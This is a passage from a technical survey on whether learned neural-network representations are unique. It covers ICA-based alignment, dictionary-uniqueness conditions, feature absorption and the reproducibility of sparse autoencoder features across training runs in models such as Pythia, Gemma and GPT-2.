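These results all concern the last layer, where an inner product connects the embedding to the output. Nelson and colleagues extend them to earlier layers, which are connected to the output by a nonlinear function. They split a network into an encoder f, which computes the representation of interest, and a decoder g, which turns it into the output. They assume that training determines the output g(f(x)) for every input x. With a squared-error loss, for example, the best output is the conditional mean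 of the target given x.

This assumption alone isn't enough, because if one encoder returns (z₁, z₂), another could return (2z₁, z₂³), with a decoder that undoes the change. Nelson and colleagues therefore limit how much the decoder may distort distances. A decoder is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if it never stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by more than that factor. If L = 0, it preserves these distances exactly.

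Suppose two networks have the same outputs, with decoders g and g̃. We can go from the first network's representation to the second's by applying g and then inverting g̃. If neither decoder distorts distances much, the combined map doesn't either. A map that preserved all distances exactly would be a rigid transformation, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts. Results from geometry bound how far a map that nearly preserves distances can be from a rigid one. The two representations therefore agree, after the best rigid transformation, to within

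ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on L. The full theorem also requires smooth, invertible decoders and convex latent spaces, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the space.

The tolerance grows quickly with L. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. Invertibility is also a strong condition for the inner layers of a language model. If a layer contains information that never affects the output, we can't recover that information from the output, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

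Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is difficult to test, but argue that common training techniques encourage it by keeping the singular values of the network's Jacobian close to 1. They controlled the condition directly in a small experiment on handwritten digits. They trained pairs of autoencoders with three-layer decoders and varied the slope α of the activation function for negative inputs. This slope bounds the bi-Lipschitz constant by 1/α³, which is 1 for a linear network (α = 1) and 8 for α = 0.5. As predicted, pairs with smaller constants agreed better after a rigid transformation.

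### Choosing the axes with ICA

Identifying a representation up to a rigid transformation leaves its axes undetermined, so Nelson and colleagues whiten the trained representation and apply linear ICA to it. They prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, their coordinates after this step agree up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε², for constants K and K′.

The result doesn't assume that independent factors generated the representation. If two runs produce similar clouds of points, and one set of axes clearly scores highest on ICA's measure of non-Gaussianity, ICA will find similar axes in both runs, whether or not those axes are meaningful.

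The test compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data. The table gives the average distance between matched representations after different kinds of alignment, as a fraction of the latent space's diameter. The masked autoencoders learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Pair of networks | Best reordering | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
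| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Without matched examples, ICA achieved 59 per cent of the improvement of the best rigid map for the masked autoencoders, 40 per cent for the classifiers and 25 per cent for the language models. For the Pythia pair, the best linear map left 60 per cent of the error that remained after reordering alone, so Nelson and colleagues' description of the language models' linear alignment as excellent seems generous for that pair. For the masked autoencoders, a linear map did three times as well as a rigid one, which suggests that their decoders stretch some directions more than others.

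#### Recovering known factors

To recover the true factors, the theorem further assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the true mixing function also nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. The limit on the mixing function rules out the strongly distorted alternatives that make nonlinear ICA impossible in general.

The pictures of squares show when this is plausible. If a square of fixed size moves slightly to the right, a thin strip of pixels turns white on one side and another turns black on the other. The area of these strips depends on how far the square moves but not on where it starts, so equal movements produce equal changes. If the size also varies, the same movement changes more pixels for a larger square, so the distortion stays limited only if the sizes stay between a positive minimum and a maximum.

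Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image data sets, varied only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and applied ICA to the result. They scored modularity, the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes only one factor.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
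| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

ICA greatly improved the scores on the three sets of computer-generated pictures but made little difference on MPI3D, which consists of real photographs. The paper calls its results state of the art, but it took the competing scores from a 2023 study by Hsu and colleagues and left out latent quantisation, the method that study introduced. All the methods used the true factors to select the best models, so the scores show what is possible rather than what a user without labels would get.

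#### Separating biology from laboratory conditions

The final experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. These images differ between laboratories, microscopes and experiments for reasons unrelated to biology. Such differences are called batch effects, and Nelson and colleagues wanted to separate them from the effects of editing a gene. They trained a classifier to distinguish edited cells from untreated ones on 80 per cent of the sample plates and tested it on the rest. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

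| Edited gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA gave the best result for every gene, although whitening alone accounted for more than half of each improvement. The random rotation is a useful control because it preserves all the information in the whitened representation. The axes still affect the result because the classifier consists of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. ICA also concentrated the useful information in fewer coordinates. After ICA, the most important quarter of the coordinates predicted the edit 39 per cent better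 than the rest, compared with 16 per cent in the original representation and 29 per cent after the random rotation.

The ICA axes were therefore more useful than arbitrary ones on new plates, as we would expect if they separated biology from batch effects. But the experiment didn't measure how much batch information remained in the most useful coordinates, and nobody knows the true biological factors behind these images.

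## When a sparse dictionary of features is unique

Linear ICA returns at most as many coordinates as a representation has dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. Sparse autoencoders address this by allowing more directions than dimensions and using only a few of them for each input.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

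Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a language model reads the word "Canada". Its activation, the vector of internal values at that point, might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

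Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. With 40 active features of strength 1, the activation's inner product with an inactive feature's direction is typically about √40 × 0.036 ≈ 0.23, compared with about 1 for an active feature. With 4,096 active features, the inner product for an inactive feature would be about 2.3, and we couldn't tell active features from inactive ones.

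A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features from the activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual design, which has three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one score for each direction in the dictionary.
2. A sparsifying step sets most of the scores to zero. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest. The result is the code z.
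3. The decoder computes x̂ = Dz + b. The columns of D are the atoms of the dictionary, and b is a constant vector.

Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions add an L1 penalty instead of fixing k. This penalty is a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights in z. Researchers call a coordinate of the code, together with its atom, a latent. As Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which includes most of what we know about when such codes are unique.

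### Three atoms in a plane

Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, a at 0 degrees, b at 60 and c at 120. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (½, √3/2) and (−½, √3/2), so b = a + c.

If every activation is a multiple of one atom, its code is unique, because the atoms lie on three different lines. If two atoms may be active, the same activation has several codes:

a + b = 2a + c = 2b − c.

An L1 penalty would select the first, because its absolute weights add up to 2 instead of 3. This would be the wrong answer if the network had produced the activation as 2a + c.

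In general, codes with at most k active atoms are unique exactly when any 2k atoms are linearly independent. If two such codes, z and z′, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero weights. If any 2k atoms are linearly independent, this is possible only when z = z′. Conversely, if some 2k atoms are dependent, a combination of them with non-zero weights equals zero. We can split its terms across the equation, with at most k on each side, to get two codes for one vector, as in b = a + c.

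This requirement is called the spark condition. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, and it must exceed 2k. Our three atoms have a spark of 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, a direct check would involve testing about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

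Mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Suppose some 2k atoms are dependent, and consider the one with the largest weight in the equation between them. The other 2k − 1 atoms have to cancel it, but each contributes at most μ times that weight in its direction, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. Codes are therefore unique whenever

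k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For the three atoms μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, which correctly allows one active atom but not two.

This guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions the limit is about 0.033, so even with the best possible arrangement of atoms, codes are guaranteed to be unique only up to 15 active atoms. SAEs often use more, and their codes may still be unique, but we can't prove it from coherence alone.

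Linear independence isn't enough in practice either, because SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. Two atoms one degree apart are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the reconstruction by only 0.017. A small error can therefore move the whole weight from one latent to another. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such cases by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

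for every code z with at most a given number of active atoms. If this holds for 2k active atoms with δ below 1, two k-atom codes whose reconstructions differ by ε can differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). Any two of our three atoms satisfy it with δ = 0.5. All three together don't satisfy it for any δ below 1, since a − b + c = 0.

### Unique dictionaries and unique codes

So far we have assumed that we know the dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn it, so we need to ask whether the data determine the atoms. In the example with a, b and c and two active atoms, we could know the dictionary exactly and still not know the code. Conversely, suppose two features always occur together but vary independently in strength. Their contributions span a plane, and any two independent directions in that plane could serve as the atoms. Each choice gives a unique code, but the data don't determine which choice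 is right.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are unique. For example, suppose each code uses one atom (k = 1) and the data lie on three lines. A dictionary of three atoms must then have one atom on each line to reproduce the data, so it is unique up to order and scale. For larger k, they prove that the spark condition is still enough if the data contain sufficiently varied codes. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k-atom codes then has the same atoms and gives the same codes, up to order and scale.

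The difficulty is the amount of data. One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that is about 10⁹⁸ examples. Fewer may be enough, but no language model will produce every combination of features, because many make no sense.

The theorem also assumes that a sparse dictionary generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops this assumption and studies what must be true of any dictionary that is optimal for the data. This approach suits language models better, because nobody knows whether their activations are really sums of a few features.

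### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This definition describes statistical rather than structural identifiability.

They first prove an impossibility theorem for codes. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that produces k-atom codes, another encoder reconstructs every input equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. Stable atoms therefore don't guarantee stable codes. The proof starts with k perpendicular atoms and adds two tilted atoms in the plane spanned by the last two of them. We can write any vector in that plane as a combination of either pair, much as we could with a, b and c.

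The paper's abstract presents its theory as showing that SAEs are highly unstable, but this theorem proves only that bad dictionaries exist, not that training finds them. In the construction, all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional space. With k = 40, such a dictionary would reconstruct 768-dimensional activations badly unless the activations nearly fitted into 40 dimensions.

#### An isometry condition on observed codes

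The ordinary RIP covers every combination of atoms, including those that never occur. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the atoms that are active in either of two codes drawn at random from the data, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy it have nearly the same atoms and codes if three further conditions hold:

- both reconstruct almost every input with a small error;
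- the sets of active atoms vary enough, so that, for example, each atom is sometimes the only one that two codes share;
- the weights within each set vary freely enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.

The remaining disagreement tends to zero as the reconstruction error does. The second condition excludes features that always occur together. The researchers corrected the third condition after formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and finding that their original version of the condition was too weak.

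One estimate of the isometry condition uses the atoms with the 2k largest scores for an input. The eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products would all be 1 if the atoms were perpendicular, so the estimate is the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. The estimate can be low even when the guarantee fails, because a single zero eigenvalue among the 80 makes the atoms dependent, which breaks the guarantee, but adds only 1/80 ≈ 0.013 to the average.

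#### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed a standard TopK autoencoder in three ways. First, they allowed negative weights and kept the k scores with the largest absolute values (AbsTopK). With only positive weights, an SAE needs separate atoms for opposite directions, d and −d, which gives the dictionary the highest possible coherence. Second, they penalised the isometry score. Third, they replaced the single encoding step with five. A one-step encoder scores each atom without accounting for whether another active atom already explains the same part of the activation, which is the same problem as in the fire and burglary example. Repeated steps let the encoder correct its first estimate.

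They tested the changes on synthetic data made from 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions. They also used activations of the same size from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, again with 4,096 atoms, and k = 40. In the table, once atoms are matched between two runs, code overlap is the share of atoms active in either run that are active in both. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Each column adds a change to those in the previous column.

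| Data and measure | TopK | AbsTopK | Isometry penalty | Five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, reconstruction error | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.001 |
| Synthetic, code overlap | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, atom similarity | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M, reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-160M, code overlap | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
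| Pythia-160M, atom similarity | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2, reconstruction error | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.191 |
| DINOv2, code overlap | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |
| DINOv2, atom similarity | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.807 |

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder nearly solved the problem. The AbsTopK dictionary was already good, but its encoder couldn't make full use of it. Keeping that dictionary but choosing the atoms with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom that best explains what is left, raised the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. On a harder synthetic test with clustered atoms, the overlap similarly rose from 0.149 for TopK to 0.873 with all three changes.

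On real activations, the five-step encoder again had the lowest reconstruction error, but its codes and atoms were less stable than those of any other method, including the ordinary TopK autoencoder. On Pythia, two runs of the five-step encoder shared about 22 of the 40 active atoms for a typical token, compared with 31 for AbsTopK alone. The isometry penalty also reduced stability on Pythia, although it increased code overlap on DINOv2. Only the change to signed weights improved both measures of stability on both models.

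Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and add that the dictionaries may be too small. The synthetic data are sums of a few atoms, so an exact solution exists. With real activations, the error stayed at about 0.15 or more for inputs of length 1. Many dictionaries may fit equally well at that level, and a more flexible encoder could reach more of them. The theorem guarantees little in this case because its guarantee weakens as the error grows.

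The choice of autoencoder also made little difference to how well simple classifiers could detect known concepts from a few latents. On Pythia, the classifiers had an accuracy of about 0.91 with all four versions.

### Absorption

Even a stable dictionary may contain the wrong features. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is a perpendicular direction for this particular word. The code for "short" has two active latents if the atoms are s and w, but only one if they are s and s + w. Other words that start with S use s in both cases. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the second gives a sparser code.

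*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption. A latent for "starts with S" appears to track the first letter, but it stays inactive on "short" because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. The paper demonstrates the effect with four perpendicular features and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE learned one latent for feature 0 without feature 1 and another for the sum of the two. It still recovered the other two features.

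This setting also violates the richness condition of Nelson and colleagues. Any two codes that contain w also contain s, so w is never the only atom they share. The sparser dictionary, with s and s + w, doesn't have this problem, because s is no longer active on "short". Independent runs could therefore all converge to the absorbed version, which would make the SAE statistically identifiable but structurally wrong.

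Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent in an SAE for its fourth layer detected words that start with S with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but missed "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. That latent's atom contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its atom. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

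*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It finds that an absorbing latent's concept generally overlaps with the letter's without either containing the other, and that the SAE uses the more specific concept where they overlap. This weakens the case for a strict hierarchy, but the practical problem remains, since a latent can match a concept on most examples and still miss others without warning. In one group of SAEs, absorption accounted for 50 to 71 per cent of the words that a letter's main latents missed, so it isn't the only cause of such errors.

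General features can also replace specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for this opposite effect, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" merge into a shared fruit direction. Suppose k of the specific features are active, each active latent costs λ, and each feature that we replace with the shared direction adds a squared error of α². Separate latents cost kλ, while one shared latent costs λ + kα². The shared direction is cheaper when

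λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active features and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. A stronger sparsity penalty can therefore remove real distinctions, even if the dictionary is large enough to represent them.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0, the average number of active latents, has a right value, and that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

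For example, suppose a feature f is active in half the inputs where another feature g is active, and rarely otherwise. Both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, but the SAE can use only one atom per input. If g's atom points exactly along g, the average squared error on inputs that contain g is 0.5. Tilting the atom 32 degrees towards f reduces this error to 0.19, but the atom then represents neither feature correctly.

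Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in a toy model with five features, two of them active on average. An SAE with L0 = 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four latents each picked up a component of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four. The component was negative when the correlation was negative.

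In a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 at L0 = 5, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Someone who compared SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but left many latents intact. Lowering L0 to the right value fixed an SAE that started with too many active latents, but raising it didn't fully fix one that started with too few.

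The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Mixed atoms share components, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for an L0 at which the average absolute cosine between atoms is low. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers based on a few latents also performed best around that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The features in the main toy models were also perpendicular, which favours a measure based on how close the atoms are to perpendicular.

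A larger L0 makes uniqueness harder to guarantee. With 200 active atoms, the spark condition applies to every set of 400.

### Learning from differences between texts

We can decompose the difference between two activations instead of decomposing each one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three change. If the activation is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, the unchanged concepts cancel in the difference, so the autoencoder has to represent only the changes.

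This avoids the problem of having more features than dimensions, provided the total number of concepts that change across all pairs is no larger than the number of dimensions. The theorem assumes that the directions of these concepts are linearly independent and that the changes span all of those directions. Perfect reconstruction then recovers the changes up to an invertible linear mixing, as in the earlier results on prediction training, and sparsity removes the mixing.

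This last step requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pair of texts where the other stays the same. Suppose there are three concepts and every pair of texts changes exactly two of them, with each combination equally common. The condition holds, although no pair isolates a single concept. The true description has two non-zero changes per pair. If we replace the first concept with the sum of the first two, the new coordinate changes in every pair, and the average number of non-zero changes rises to 2.33. Joshi and colleagues prove that any mixing increases this average, so the sparsest solution gives the concepts up to order and scale.

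They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the MCC with labelled concepts for their method, for GemmaScope (a published collection of SAEs) and for linear probes trained on the labels.

| Data set | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
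| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The advantage over GemmaScope was large on the constructed data but small on refusal and TruthfulQA, and the Bias in Bios result varied widely between runs. The experiments also departed from the theorem. The autoencoder had as many latents as the activation had dimensions, not one per changing concept. Training limited the average sum of the absolute changes instead of the number of non-zero changes, which isn't differentiable. Joshi and colleagues don't claim their method is better than SAEs in general.

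Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. In one test, a direction for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on this test.

The theorem doesn't cover absorption when concepts are either present or absent, because it requires the changes to vary continuously in size. Suppose s is the feature for starting with S and w is the feature specific to the word "short". Replacing "short" with "silly" removes only w, which is one change in a dictionary with atoms s and w but two in the absorbed dictionary, whose atoms are s and s + w. Replacing "short" with "hat" removes both features, which is two changes in the first dictionary but one in the absorbed dictionary. Most words don't start with S, so the absorbed dictionary would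 again be sparser on randomly chosen pairs. We could instead choose more pairs that share a first letter, but we would need to know in advance which feature to separate.

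## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

We can't check the uniqueness conditions for sparse dictionaries directly on a language model, but we can train an autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. Any disagreement then comes from the training, not the data. This comparison tests statistical identifiability.

### Counting shared features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two runs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the atoms and once using the encoder's vectors, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

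EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, says in a blog post that this threshold excludes over 99 per cent of the latents on which the two pairings disagree. The threshold still allows large differences, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. In the earlier example of absorption, one run might represent the word "short" with the atom w and another with s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S". If s and w are equally long, the similarity is 0.71, so the atoms pass the threshold even though only one includes s.

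Pairing 131,000 latents one to one took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, so some researchers look for each latent's nearest neighbour in the other run instead. Several latents can then match the same one. Suppose one run has a latent for fruit with direction f, and another has latents for apples and bananas with directions f + u and f + v, where f, u and v are perpendicular and equally long. The apple and banana latents each have a similarity of 0.71 with the fruit latent. The nearest-neighbour rule counts both as matched, but one-to-one pairing counts only one.

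Paulo and Belrose found that the choice between these rules made little difference to their results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found a much larger gap on images of handwritten digits. With one training recipe, 48 per cent of atoms had a nearest neighbour above 0.7 in another run, but under 2 per cent of features passed the strict test. Because that test also compares the encoders, we can't attribute the whole gap to one-to-one pairing.

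### Why the published figures differ

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents each on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and the two shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Adding runs reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

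On Pythia, the overlap fell with more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. These results may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, found over 90 per cent of latents shared.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict with 87 per cent accuracy which texts activated it. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something unrelated. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features.

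Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. But this is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but no pair would reach the threshold of 0.7.

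The difference in measures isn't the whole explanation, because 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also compared only the atoms, used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose did on Pythia, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows how consistent SAEs can be with well-chosen training settings, but we shouldn't expect the same consistency from an SAE trained for another purpose.

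Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The rarest features, with at most 2.4 activations per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. The two studies' results conflict on architecture, since Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than those with an L1 penalty. Their L1 autoencoders had many rarely active latents, which lower the average consistency over all latents and may explain the conflict.

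Two runs can both find the true features and still have low consistency. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The true features had close matches in the learned dictionaries, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare latents differently. We can conclude from a disagreement between two runs that at least one failed to recover the true factors only if there are as many latents as factors.

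Removing spare latents can therefore make an SAE look more consistent. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, and the share of live features that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, and the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare their SAEs with small ones trained without the penalty.

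### Features that nearly always or almost never reappear

Comparing two runs can show how many features match, but not how reliably a particular feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each atom in one run, they checked whether its nearest neighbour in each of the other 95 runs had a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

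On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The table compares several kinds of SAE on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
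|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, though it used more active latents, so the trade-off isn't strict. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

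Wider dictionaries were less stable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but this isn't a general rule. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 per cent on GPT-2's layer 4, but rose from 6 to 47 per cent on Pythia-160M's layer 7.

#### What the unstable features do

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. To compensate for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the codes. Removing stable features still reduced the explained variance much more. It also did much more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the altered reconstructions back into the model.

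Automatically generated descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. Many unstable features seemed to respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

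These results suggest that unstable features matter little for average performance. They don't show that we can ignore every unstable feature, because one that is active on a few tokens in a million could hardly change the average loss, however much it affects those tokens.

#### The same subspace with different axes

An atom can fail to reappear because the new run represents the same part of the activation space with different atoms. The previous section used three atoms in a plane, a at 0 degrees, b at 60 and c at 120. If we allow negative weights, a and b can together reproduce every point in the plane, and so can a and c. Suppose one run learns a and b and another learns a and c. The two copies of a match perfectly, but b and c have a similarity of only 0.5, so b counts as missing although both runs cover the same plane.

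Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

Unstable features in GPT-2 also share a region of the space across runs. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms capture most of the variance in another run's unstable atoms that the same number of the second run's own directions would capture. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable atoms in one run worked almost as well in another.

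The shared region is large, however. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the atoms substantially use, was about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable atoms. Even a randomly chosen 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65 per cent of a typical atom's squared length, so the overlap is better evidence when it involves far fewer directions. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from a different choice of axes.

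Combining several runs can also produce a more stable SAE. The researchers pooled the atoms from different runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, the method requires several training runs, and some of the selected features became less reproducible during the final training.

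### More training data

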